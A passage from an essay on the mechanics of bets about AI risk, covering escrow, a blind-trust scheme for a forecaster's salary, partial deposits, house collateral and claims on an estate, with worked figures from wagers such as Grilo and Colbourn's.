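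Escrow did not prevent this, since the dispute was never about payment. A bet on an AI disaster that left survivors could have the same problem. If a power grid failed and many people died, investigators might never establish whether an AI had acted on its own, someone had used it as a weapon, or the equipment had broken down. The first two causes count differently under Yudkowsky's terms with Caplan.

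### A forecaster's salary in a blind trust

In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, Tabarrok proposed using escrow to give Nate Silver a stake in the accuracy of his forecasts, even if he never volunteered to bet. The *New York Times* would hold back part of Silver's salary and bet it at the odds implied by his model. The newspaper would choose the side at random and tell Silver which one he had only after the election. Silver would then have no financial reason to prefer either candidate, but would have good reason to want an accurate model.

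The second part works only if opponents can refuse the bet. Suppose Silver's model gives Obama a 75% chance when the true chance is 60%. If Silver paid 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Obama wins, he would lose 15 cents on average, and if he sold one at that price, he would gain 15 cents on average. If someone always had to take the other side, choosing randomly between buying and selling would make his bad model cost him nothing on average. Well-informed opponents who were free to refuse would accept only the trades that lost Silver money.

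An AI company could do this with a researcher's forecasts of milestones. Because the employer would place the bets, they wouldn't show whether the researcher was willing to bet, but they might make the researcher more careful about which numbers to publish. The delay would be a problem, because a forecast for 2040 would tie up part of a salary for over a decade, whereas Silver would have had his money back within weeks. The scheme also couldn't cover extinction, because a bet that it would happen could never pay out.

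### Security for a bet on extinction

Escrow guarantees that the loser's money is there at the end, but someone must still be alive to receive it. In a direct bet on extinction, the Farsight Fund could hold the stakes safely until the last day, but no foundation would remain to name the winner and no charity would remain to spend the winnings. Gwern's bibliography lists a 2008–2018 Long Bets entry on the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that this particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, in which case nobody could have collected.

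Prepayment gets around this by giving the pessimist money to spend before the end, but full escrow would tie that money up. Under Grilo's terms, Colbourn's cause received €10,000, and he will owe €20,000, before adjusting for inflation, after 3.67 years. If he had needed to deposit €20,000 at the start, he would have had €10,000 less to use before 2028 than if he had never bet. Even if the deposit earned 5% a year, he would have needed to put in about €16,700.

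A smaller deposit is a possible compromise. If Colbourn had put €5,000 from the bet into an account earning 5%, it would have grown to about €6,000, and he could have spent the other €5,000 at once. Grilo, who could have earned 5% elsewhere, needed a 60% chance of repayment to break even without security. With €6,000 guaranteed, he would have needed only a 43% chance of getting the rest. But Colbourn would have had half as much to spend and still owed the whole debt.

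Pledging a house doesn't tie up cash, but a mortgaged house is less reliable security because the bank normally gets its money first. If a house is worth €300,000 and the owner owes the bank €220,000, a forced sale at 20% below that value would leave €20,000. That is just enough to pay someone in Grilo's position, and a slightly lower price would leave too little. House prices might also fall in a world where AI had put many people out of work without killing anyone, and a pessimist would then be least able to pay from income.

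Securing the bet against a house makes it safer for the optimist, but a pessimist with enough equity to do this can often borrow against the house from a bank at far less than the 20.8% a year that Colbourn is paying. Such security therefore mainly helps people like Colbourn, who had property but no stable income to show a bank.

The bettors could also agree that the optimist has a claim on the pessimist's estate. Yudkowsky's terms do something similar by passing the debt to his heirs. Such a claim lets the pessimist spend freely, but they could then die with nothing left to collect. The claim is useful if the pessimist dies before the deadline, but much less useful if they survive it and refuse to pay. If the optimist then had to wait 40 years for the estate, a €20,000 payment would be worth only about €2,800 on the day it was due, assuming a 5% annual return.
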